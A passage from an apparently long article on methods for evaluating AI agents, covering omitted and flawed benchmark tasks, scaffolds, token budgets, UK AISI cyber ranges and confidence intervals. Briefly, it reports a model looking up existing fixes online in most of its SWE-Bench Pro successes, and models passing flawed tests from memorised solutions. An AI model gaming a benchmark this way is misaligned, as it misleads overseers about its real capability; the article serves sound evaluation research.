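Results from other agents can narrow the range. The research organization Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved all 484 and would have failed the other 16. In public results, models had solved 11 of those 16 at least once, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Leaving out those 16 tasks lowers GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

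### Why the tasks were left out

OpenAI says in one place on its page that the solutions to the 23 missing tasks "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure, and in another that the tasks "could not run" on it. Either reason is unrelated to how well GPT-5 did. OpenAI also described the remaining 477 tasks as a fixed subset that it had validated on its own systems. Epoch AI had similar trouble with tests that needed network access and with incompatible software versions. A missing licence for a commercial program would be another reason unrelated to a model's performance.

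Omissions that don't depend on the results can still change the mix of tasks. Comparing OpenAI's list of the 23 tasks with Willison's count shows that those tasks are spread very unevenly.

| Project | Tasks | Omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pylint | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| matplotlib | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| astropy | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| requests | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| pytest | 19 | 2 | 11% |
| sphinx | 44 | 4 | 9% |
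| scikit-learn | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| django | 231 | 2 | 1% |
| Four other projects | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Omitting these tasks has little effect on the weighted mean, where Django's share of the tasks rises from 46% to 48%. If each project had equal weight, however, the range of possible scores on the full benchmark would be 8.4 points wide instead of 4.6, because the omitted tasks are concentrated in small projects.

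Limits on task size can also change the mix of tasks. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI chose 30 machine-learning competitions from those in MLE-bench with less than 50 gigabytes of data and a running time under 10 hours. A limit set in advance can't favour a particular model's lucky results, but the score is weak evidence of performance on larger projects, which may well be harder.

Random selection avoids this problem. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random subset of 50 tasks that makes the test cheaper to run. Because the tasks were chosen at random, an ordinary margin of error applies to the subset score. This margin is far narrower than the range given by the formula for omitted tasks. Under that formula, a score of 70% on the subset would allow anything from 7% to 97% on the full benchmark.

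The most serious bias comes from dropping tasks after seeing the results. Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of success on every one of 100 tasks. The evaluator runs each agent once on each task, inspects the 50 or so tasks that the first agent failed, and drops half of them as unfair. The first agent now has about 50 successes on 75 tasks, or 67%, while the second still averages 50% because the evaluator didn't inspect its failures.

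Dropping saturated tasks, which every leading agent solves, lowers scores and widens gaps. If two agents both solve the same half of a benchmark and score 60% and 40% on the other half, their overall scores are 80% and 70%. Dropping the saturated half doubles the gap to 20 points. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a revised MLE-bench of 72 tasks, which replaces the saturated and uninformative problems in the original 2024 benchmark with newer ones. The revised benchmark distinguishes new models better, but its results are not comparable with those on the 30 competitions in the GPT-5.5 card.

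Flawed tasks are harder to handle because there is good reason to remove them, but the evidence of their flaws often comes from failed attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

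An audit of failures can find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will usually miss tests that accept wrong ones. Removing only the 82 flawed tasks would therefore raise scores. The best published score at the time, 80.9%, would rise to almost 97% if that model had failed all 82. The real increase would probably be smaller, because models sometimes pass flawed tests by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI found signs that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the tasks in training, and in February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

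OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Like the first audit, this one used model attempts to flag suspicious tasks, but it looked both for tests that reject correct solutions and for tests that accept incorrect ones. Human reviewers judged that overly lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

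### Making results on different subsets comparable

The first step is to list the task identifiers in the subset. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, so anyone with another agent's results for each task can recompute that agent's score on the same 477 tasks. A count of the missing tasks is much less useful, because if we know only that one laboratory omitted 23 tasks and another 16, the two subsets could share anywhere from 461 to 477 tasks.

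Task identifiers matter just as much after an audit. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that developers should report what they removed and give a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken and nobody outside OpenAI knows which, that model's score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

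The second step is to publish the result for each task. A developer that wants to keep the tasks secret can identify them by code numbers, as long as each task keeps the same number in every report.

With task identifiers and results, a reader can take the third step and compare the agents only on the tasks that both attempted. This removes the risk of Simpson's paradox, though the conclusion applies only to the shared tasks. Results on identical tasks may still not be comparable if the tasks run on live software. Irregular, which maintains the FrontierCyber benchmark, updates it as real systems change and advises comparing models only on the same version and at the same time, because a vulnerability unknown in June may be public by September. If two agents share only some tasks, a statistical model can use those tasks to link their results on the rest.

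When scores can't be compared on shared tasks, the last resort is to show the range each score could take given its missing tasks. If the ranges don't overlap, the missing tasks can't change the order of the scores.

If both agents skipped the same tasks, a simpler check is to compare the lead, counted in tasks, with the number of tasks skipped. GPT-5 beat o3 by 5.8 points on the 477 tasks, a lead of about 28 tasks. Since 23 were missing, GPT-5 would still be ahead on all 500 if o3 had solved every missing task and GPT-5 had solved none. On CVE-Bench, a model would need a lead of more than six tasks out of 34, or about 18 points, to be certain of leading on all 40. GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than earlier models, so the six missing tasks could have reversed the order.

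## Fixing and reporting the model version, scaffold and budget

Two laboratories can run the same tasks, count success the same way and still get results 20 percentage points apart, because they set up the agent differently. A success rate measures how one version of a model performs in one scaffold with one budget.

### Changing the scaffold

GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's developers. The gap closed when Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026) raised the time limits to 32 times their normal length. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex seems mainly to have made the models faster, so its advantage depends on the time limit.

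In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the benchmark's kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

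The best scaffold can also differ between models. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A laboratory that tested every model with Browser-Use would have unintentionally favoured Claude.

Leaderboards often hide the effect of the scaffold. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9% and Opus 4.5 at 45.9%. According to a footnote, Opus 4.6 ran in the mini-swe-agent scaffold and Opus 4.5 did not. No model appeared under more than one scaffold, so readers couldn't tell how much of the six-point gain came from the new model.

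Scale AI has published two very different scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on its SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, both using the SWE-Agent scaffold. In November 2025, it listed the model at 17.65%, 5.6 points behind GPT-5. The benchmark's project page lists it at 42.70%, 6.4 points ahead of GPT-5. The higher score comes from a run with up to 250 turns (steps) and no cost limit. The lower one may come from a run with a cost limit and at most 50 turns, since Scale Labs used those limits for some results, but the November page doesn't list any limits.

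An agent's access to information also affects its score. When Cursor, which makes a code editor, restricted internet access and hid the version history of the projects in SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. With full access, Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. The restrictions also widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12 points to 19.

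### Time limits, memory and server speed

Machine resources can change a score even when the model and scaffold stay the same. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised per-attempt success rates by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably without the limits but repeatedly failed to finish within them. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so five tasks that go from never solved to always solved add 5.6 points.

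The time limit includes the time an agent spends installing software or waiting for the server that runs the model, so a slow or overloaded server leaves the agent less time to work. More than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues recorded on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the two scaffolds ran different models.

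Some limits in the previous version of the benchmark were so tight that even the reference solution could run out of memory or disk space. Buchanan and colleagues raised such limits to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and its tests need. They also cite an Anthropic study showing that infrastructure settings alone can shift coding scores. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs for Claude Opus 4.6, tasks could use up to three times their guaranteed resources, so the results aren't directly comparable with those obtained under strict limits.

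A token limit avoids the problem of slow servers, because waiting uses no tokens. But evaluators count tokens differently. Buchanan and colleagues limit output tokens, which the model writes, while UK AISI counts total tokens, which also include what the model reads. An agent rereads much of its history at every step, so ten million total tokens may allow far less work than ten million output tokens.

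### UK AISI's three token limits

UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it tracks time horizons, 50 million on its harder hacking tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges. It reports time horizons at an 80% chance of success, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is for a 50% chance.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives two reasons for keeping the lowest token limit. It makes new results comparable with old ones, and without it the success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. To find the task length at which success falls to 80%, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Even with 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview did so on all six, so the low limit may not keep the suite useful for much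 longer.

Under this token limit, the tests miss much of what recent models can do. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. According to the May post, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter. A fixed limit keeps test conditions the same over the years, but scores can increasingly understate what models could do with more tokens.

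A low token limit is enough for some questions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* paired open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed similarly. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed its closed counterpart by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens on all 96 of its tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

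### "The Last Ones" in successive reports

"The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, is useful for comparing reports because several publications give the number of complete successes in ten attempts.

| Publication, in order | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 |
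| UK AISI's first post on GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April result. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and attributes the stronger May results to it. With only ten attempts, luck could explain much of the rise from 3 to 6 successes, but the improvement is probably real because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first checkpoint never did.

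The rise from 1 to 3 for GPT-5.5 has no such explanation. OpenAI says UK AISI had access to two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused less often, but doesn't say which one attempted the range. The May post doesn't mention the earlier result. The token limit probably isn't the cause, since both publications give it as 100 million. UK AISI may have made ten new attempts, used the other checkpoint, changed the scaffold or repaired the range. Without knowing which, readers can't conclude that GPT-5.5 became three times as reliable.

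Combining figures from different months would also be a mistake. Claude Mythos Preview scored 3 of 10 in April and GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 in May, which makes the two models look equal, but Mythos Preview's score in the May post is 6 of 10.

The estimated time a human expert would need for the range's attack has also changed, from 14 hours in UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* to 20 hours in the later posts. A graph of success against human time will therefore differ depending on which estimate it uses.

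The budget matters more than any of these details. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If UK AISI had used its 2.5-million-token limit on this task, every result in the table would have been 0 of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Running more attempts does not make up for a small budget on such a task. Forty attempts with 2.5 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but all forty would probably fail.

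### A common scaffold or each developer's best

Testing models in the same scaffold avoids mistaking a difference between scaffolds for a difference between models. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Such comparisons used to be rare. Before Kapoor and colleagues ran their own tests, they found that only two of their nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

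But a common scaffold can lower some models' scores more than others'. At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scores about 20 points lower on Terminal-Bench in Terminus-2 than in Codex. If a competitor's model lost only 5 points by moving from its own best scaffold to Terminus-2, the switch would shift the gap between the two models by about 15 points against GPT-5.4.

Testing each model in its developer's best scaffold shows what a customer can achieve with the product. It is also a better guide to the danger from misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever scaffold works best. But the score then reflects both the model and the work that went into the scaffold.

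Many comparisons use a mixture of scaffolds. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up programs, tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex, a Gemini model in Gemini CLI and Grok 4.6 in grok-build. The other nine models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from other companies, ran in Claude Code. *Accelerate Bench* lists every pairing, and this is a reasonable way to compare twelve agents that someone could use today. But a low score for Kimi K3 could mean that the model is weak or that Claude Code doesn't suit it.

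The best solution is to report both kinds of result. If model A beats model B both in the common scaffold and when each runs in its own best scaffold, readers can be fairly confident that the order isn't due to the choice of scaffold. If the order changes, they should use the result whose setup is closer to their own. An evaluator who can report only one kind should use the common scaffold to track progress over time and the best available scaffold to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

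### Success-against-budget curves

A success-against-budget curve shows an agent's success rate at every budget up to the largest one tested, whereas a single success rate covers only one budget. Evaluators can draw the whole curve from one set of attempts by giving each attempt the largest budget and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. Suppose three of ten attempts succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens. The success rate is then 10% at 1 million tokens, 20% at 10 million and 30% at 50 million. This method may underestimate success at small budgets if the agent would use fewer tokens if told that the limit was low.

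The scaffold must also let the agent use a large budget. A long attempt produces more text than a model can read at once, so UK AISI gave its agents a tool that compacts their history.

If the curve of success rate against token budget rises early, the agent is efficient. If the curve is flat by the largest budget, more tokens would probably not help much, but if it is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens. METR (2026) suggests reporting the plain score when extra spending hardly changes it, and a measure that accounts for spending when it does.

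On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so 100 million tokens would bring the rate to about 35%. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, and it doesn't hold on HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

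Two curves can cross, as in this invented example.

| Cost per attempt | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 10% |
| $10 | 40% | 35% |
| $100 | 45% | 60% |

Agent X is better for someone who can spend $10 per attempt, and agent Y is better for someone who can spend $100. If each agent's success rate rises by a constant amount every time the budget doubles, the two rates are equal at about $18. An evaluator who tested only one budget could honestly report either agent as better, depending on the budget.

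Most published curves show tokens on the horizontal axis, so readers have to convert them to money before comparing models at equal cost. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the cost of one 100-million-token run on its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these rates, $1.19 buys only about 1.4 million tokens of Opus 4.6, so a fair comparison at that price is between the end of DeepSeek's curve and a point near the start of Opus's. The token figure is approximate because the price per token can change during a run.

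$85 buys one run of Opus 4.6 or about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The curve alone isn't enough to compare these options, because the comparison also depends on the chance that DeepSeek succeeds at least once in 71 attempts. If DeepSeek gets stuck at the same step every time, the extra runs don't help.

Prices change quickly, so reports should give token counts as well as costs. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 gave the best accuracy for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but the best accuracy for its cost on only one.

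Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, can help an evaluator choose a budget. Suppose an agent always spends its full budget and succeeds 5% of the time with $2 per attempt, 40% with $10 and 50% with $40. The cost per success is $40, $25 and $80, respectively, so $10 is the most economical of the three. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should still test the $40 budget, because it produces the highest success rate.

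### What to record

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version, and whether it is the released one or one with fewer refusals |
| Date | When the attempts took place |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and the average number of tokens used |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, and any changes to it |
| Tools and access | Commands, internet access and any files that might contain answers |
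| Limits | Tokens (total or output), turns, cost, time, memory and processors |
| Feedback | Whether the agent sees test results during an attempt or anything from earlier attempts |
| Safeguards | Which filters were active, and which tasks they blocked |

The evaluation date matters even when a report names the model, because companies sometimes replace the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Some services also run compressed versions of a model under the same name by default.

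Reports should give reasoning effort as a token count because the effort labels don't have a common meaning. In the software that Kapoor and colleagues used, "high" effort gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose the number for its settings. *Accelerate Bench* warns that its effort settings don't equalize computing power between companies. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher setting produced the same or lower accuracy.

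Reports should also state the benchmark's version. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to create version 2.1, some agents' scores changed by as much as 12 points.

Feedback during an attempt can make a task much easier. In *Accelerate Bench*, agents can run a public test as often as they like, and only the final program counts. An agent that had to submit its first version would presumably do worse.

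Active safeguards can change which tasks an average covers. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tested how well seven models could improve the systems that train and run AI models, using 20 tasks. Anthropic's safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on ten of the tasks, so that model's average covers only the other ten.

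## How many attempts to run and how to state the uncertainty

Even when the model version, scaffold and budget are fixed, a second set of attempts will give a slightly different success rate, and a different set of tasks may give a very different one. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the rate should describe before working out how uncertain it is.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

A success rate can describe how well an agent does on the exact tasks in a benchmark, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents the institute's February 2026 report AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of tests needs benchmark accuracy. A buyer or a regulator usually needs generalized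 accuracy, because the agent's future work won't consist of benchmark tasks.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same estimate, but the margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three sets of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

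The usual formulas for generalized accuracy treat the tasks as random draws from a population, but benchmark developers rarely choose tasks that way. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Deriving the variance

Suppose an evaluator makes N attempts at each of M tasks and averages the results. We can derive the variance of that average in four steps.

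1. On a task where the agent succeeds with probability ρ, the result of one attempt has variance ρ(1 − ρ). This is 0.25 when ρ is 0.5, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The average of N independent attempts has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N.
2. The probability ρ differs between tasks. Let τ be its standard deviation over the population of tasks, so that its variance is τ².
3. By the law of total variance, the observed success rate on a randomly drawn task has variance τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N, where E means the average over the population.
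4. Averaging over M independently drawn tasks divides this by M.

The result is:

variance of the mean = τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% margin is roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side. Increasing the number of attempts, N, reduces only E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN), the noise from repeated attempts. It does not reduce τ²/M, which reflects the choice of tasks. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so the variance is just the noise from repeated attempts.

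Take a benchmark of 21 tasks with τ = 0.35 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] = 0.1.

| Attempts per task | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 9.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 7.8 points | 1.5 points |
| No limit | 7.6 points | 0 |

If an evaluator wants to estimate the success rate on similar tasks, running five attempts per task instead of one lowers the standard error by about two points, and further attempts lower it very little. If more tasks are available, adding them is a much better use of the money. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks and one attempt at each of 105 tasks both take 105 attempts, but the standard error is 8.2 points for the first plan and 4.6 for the second.

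*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends increasing N, the number of attempts per task, until the variance from chance within tasks, E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N, is much smaller than τ², the variance in success probability ρ between tasks. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running two attempts per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

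A common mistake is to treat all MN attempts as independent tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error for generalizing to similar tasks was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 attempts gave 2.5 points. The pooled figure keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds attempts, although the benchmark still has only 20 tasks.

### What 60,000 attempts showed about noise

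The best evidence on how much an agent's results vary across repeated attempts comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, with ten full runs of each configuration. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. The scaffolds were their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each model at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0.

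| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature: mean (standard deviation) | Temperature 0: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
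| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The standard deviations measure how much the score varied from one run of all 500 tasks to the next. For example, a researcher who ran the benchmark once with Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Temperature 0 increased the variation in four of the six pairings and reduced it in none. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, partly because doing so changes the behavior of the model being measured. It can also turn attempt noise into differences between tasks, which repeated attempts cannot reduce. In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, temperature 0 eliminates the attempt noise but triples the variance between tasks, τ², from 1/12 to 1/4.

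Bjarnason and colleagues also computed pass@5 and pass^5. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 percentage points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

A power calculation estimates how many runs a comparison needs. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

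| True difference | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 points (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 (median) | σ = 1.8 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median σ, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent (9,000 attempts in total), and a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each (36,000 attempts). Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Few laboratories will pay for 36 runs of each agent, so claims of a 1-point gain on this benchmark usually deserve little weight.

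When a benchmark has only one task, noise can't be averaged out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that ranking their coding agents on one machine-learning task would take between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. But three runs were enough for a team that only wanted a good program, because it could keep the best program that followed the task's rules.

These run counts apply to accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points in R2E-Gym implies a within-task variance, E[ρ(1 − ρ)], of about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²). Given its mean of 34.4%, the between-task variance, τ², is also about 0.11. If the score were used to estimate accuracy on similar issues in other projects, its standard error would be 2.1 points after one run and would stay above 1.5 points however many runs were added.

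### Reconstructing UK AISI's margins

OpenAI doesn't define the "±" in the results it relays from UK AISI, but the margins for expert-level hacking tasks are consistent with 95% confidence intervals calculated over 21 tasks. For GPT-5.5's pass@5 of 90.5% ± 12.9%, the standard error is √(0.905 × 0.095/20), or 6.6 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 12.9. Dividing by 20 instead of 21 is the standard correction for small samples, and Miller says UK AISI's Inspect software uses a formula that includes it.

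Other readings of the "±" fit badly. If it were a single standard error, there would be about six tasks, but no number of successes out of six gives 90.5%. If it were a 99% margin, there would be about 35 tasks, and no number of successes out of 35 gives 90.5% either. The "±" is therefore very likely a 95% margin over 21 tasks, though this is an inference.

UK AISI reports a pass@1 of 66.7% ± 15.9%. It probably averaged the five attempts at each task and then computed the standard error over the 21 averages, which is the right method for generalized accuracy. Treating all 105 attempts as independent would give a margin of 9.0 points, and running one attempt per task would give 20 or 21. The published margin lies in between, as we would expect from averaging by task. These figures imply that τ is about 0.34 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] about 0.11, close to the values in the 21-task example above.

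For those 21 tasks alone, the margin would be only about 6 points. This changes the comparison with GPT-5.4, whose pass@1 was 52.4% ± 19.2%.

| Question | GPT-5.5's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Is GPT-5.5 better on these 21 tasks? | 14.3 points | about 8 points |
| Is GPT-5.5 better on similar tasks? | 14.3 points | 25 points, without task-level results |

GPT-5.5 was almost certainly better on the tasks UK AISI used. It is less certain to be better on expert-level hacking tasks in general, and the published figures aren't enough to determine whether it is.

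### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

UK AISI gives GPT-5.5's pass@5 as 90.5% ± 12.9 points, which puts the upper bound at 103.4%, above the maximum possible rate. The formula for the margin relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The approximation is poor here because there are only 21 tasks and the success rate is near 100%.

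Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, so they knew the true value each time. The "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

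The approximation fails completely when an agent solves every task, because the estimated standard error is then zero. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 34% chance of solving all 21 tasks in a single run, in which case the report would give 100% ± 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead, each of which takes a line or two of code. For 19 successes in 21 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 97%. It extends much further below the observed rate of 90.5% than above it, which is appropriate because the rate cannot exceed 100%. They also tested the Clopper–Pearson interval, known as "exact", which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

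Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, so Bowyer and colleagues disagree with him less than their title suggests. Their warning against using the theorem on small benchmarks does apply to agent benchmarks, which often have between 20 and 200 tasks. But the Wilson formula requires one success or failure per task. An evaluator who enters 70 successes in 105 attempts at 21 tasks repeats the mistake of pooling the attempts. For averages over several attempts, a Bayesian model with separate levels for tasks and attempts is a better choice.

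### One, three and six successes in ten

The exact and Wilson intervals apply directly to repeated attempts at a single scenario. Results on UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" include 1, 3 and 6 complete successes, each out of ten attempts.

| Successes in 10 | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.8% to 40.4% | −8.6% to 28.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
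| 6 | 26.2% to 87.8% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 29.6% to 90.4% |

AISI reported 6 successes for the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and 3 for the older one. By Fisher's exact test, if both checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all success probabilities equally likely gives a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint is better on this range. That makes it a reasonable bet, but the evidence is weak. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

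The rise from 1 to 3 successes for GPT-5.5 is even weaker evidence. Chance would produce a gap at least that large 58% of the time, so a change of checkpoint or scaffold isn't needed to explain it.

Ten attempts are also too few to detect rare successes reliably. An agent that fails all ten could still have a success probability of up to 31%, by the exact interval. To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts, all failures. A result of 0 of 10 is therefore little reassurance about a dangerous capability that an attacker could try to use thousands of times.

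### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and compute the standard error of the mean difference. This paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both agents. Suppose agent A solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 285, with one attempt each.

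| What the reader knows | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two totals | 3 points | −3.1 to 9.1 |
| 70 tasks that only A solved, 55 that only B solved | 3 points | −1.4 to 7.4 |
| 20 tasks that only A solved, 5 that only B solved | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 |

The totals are the same in every row, but only the last is good evidence that A is better.

Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across tasks. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance without requiring more attempts. (Miller writes that the variance falls by a third in this case, but the formula gives a half.)

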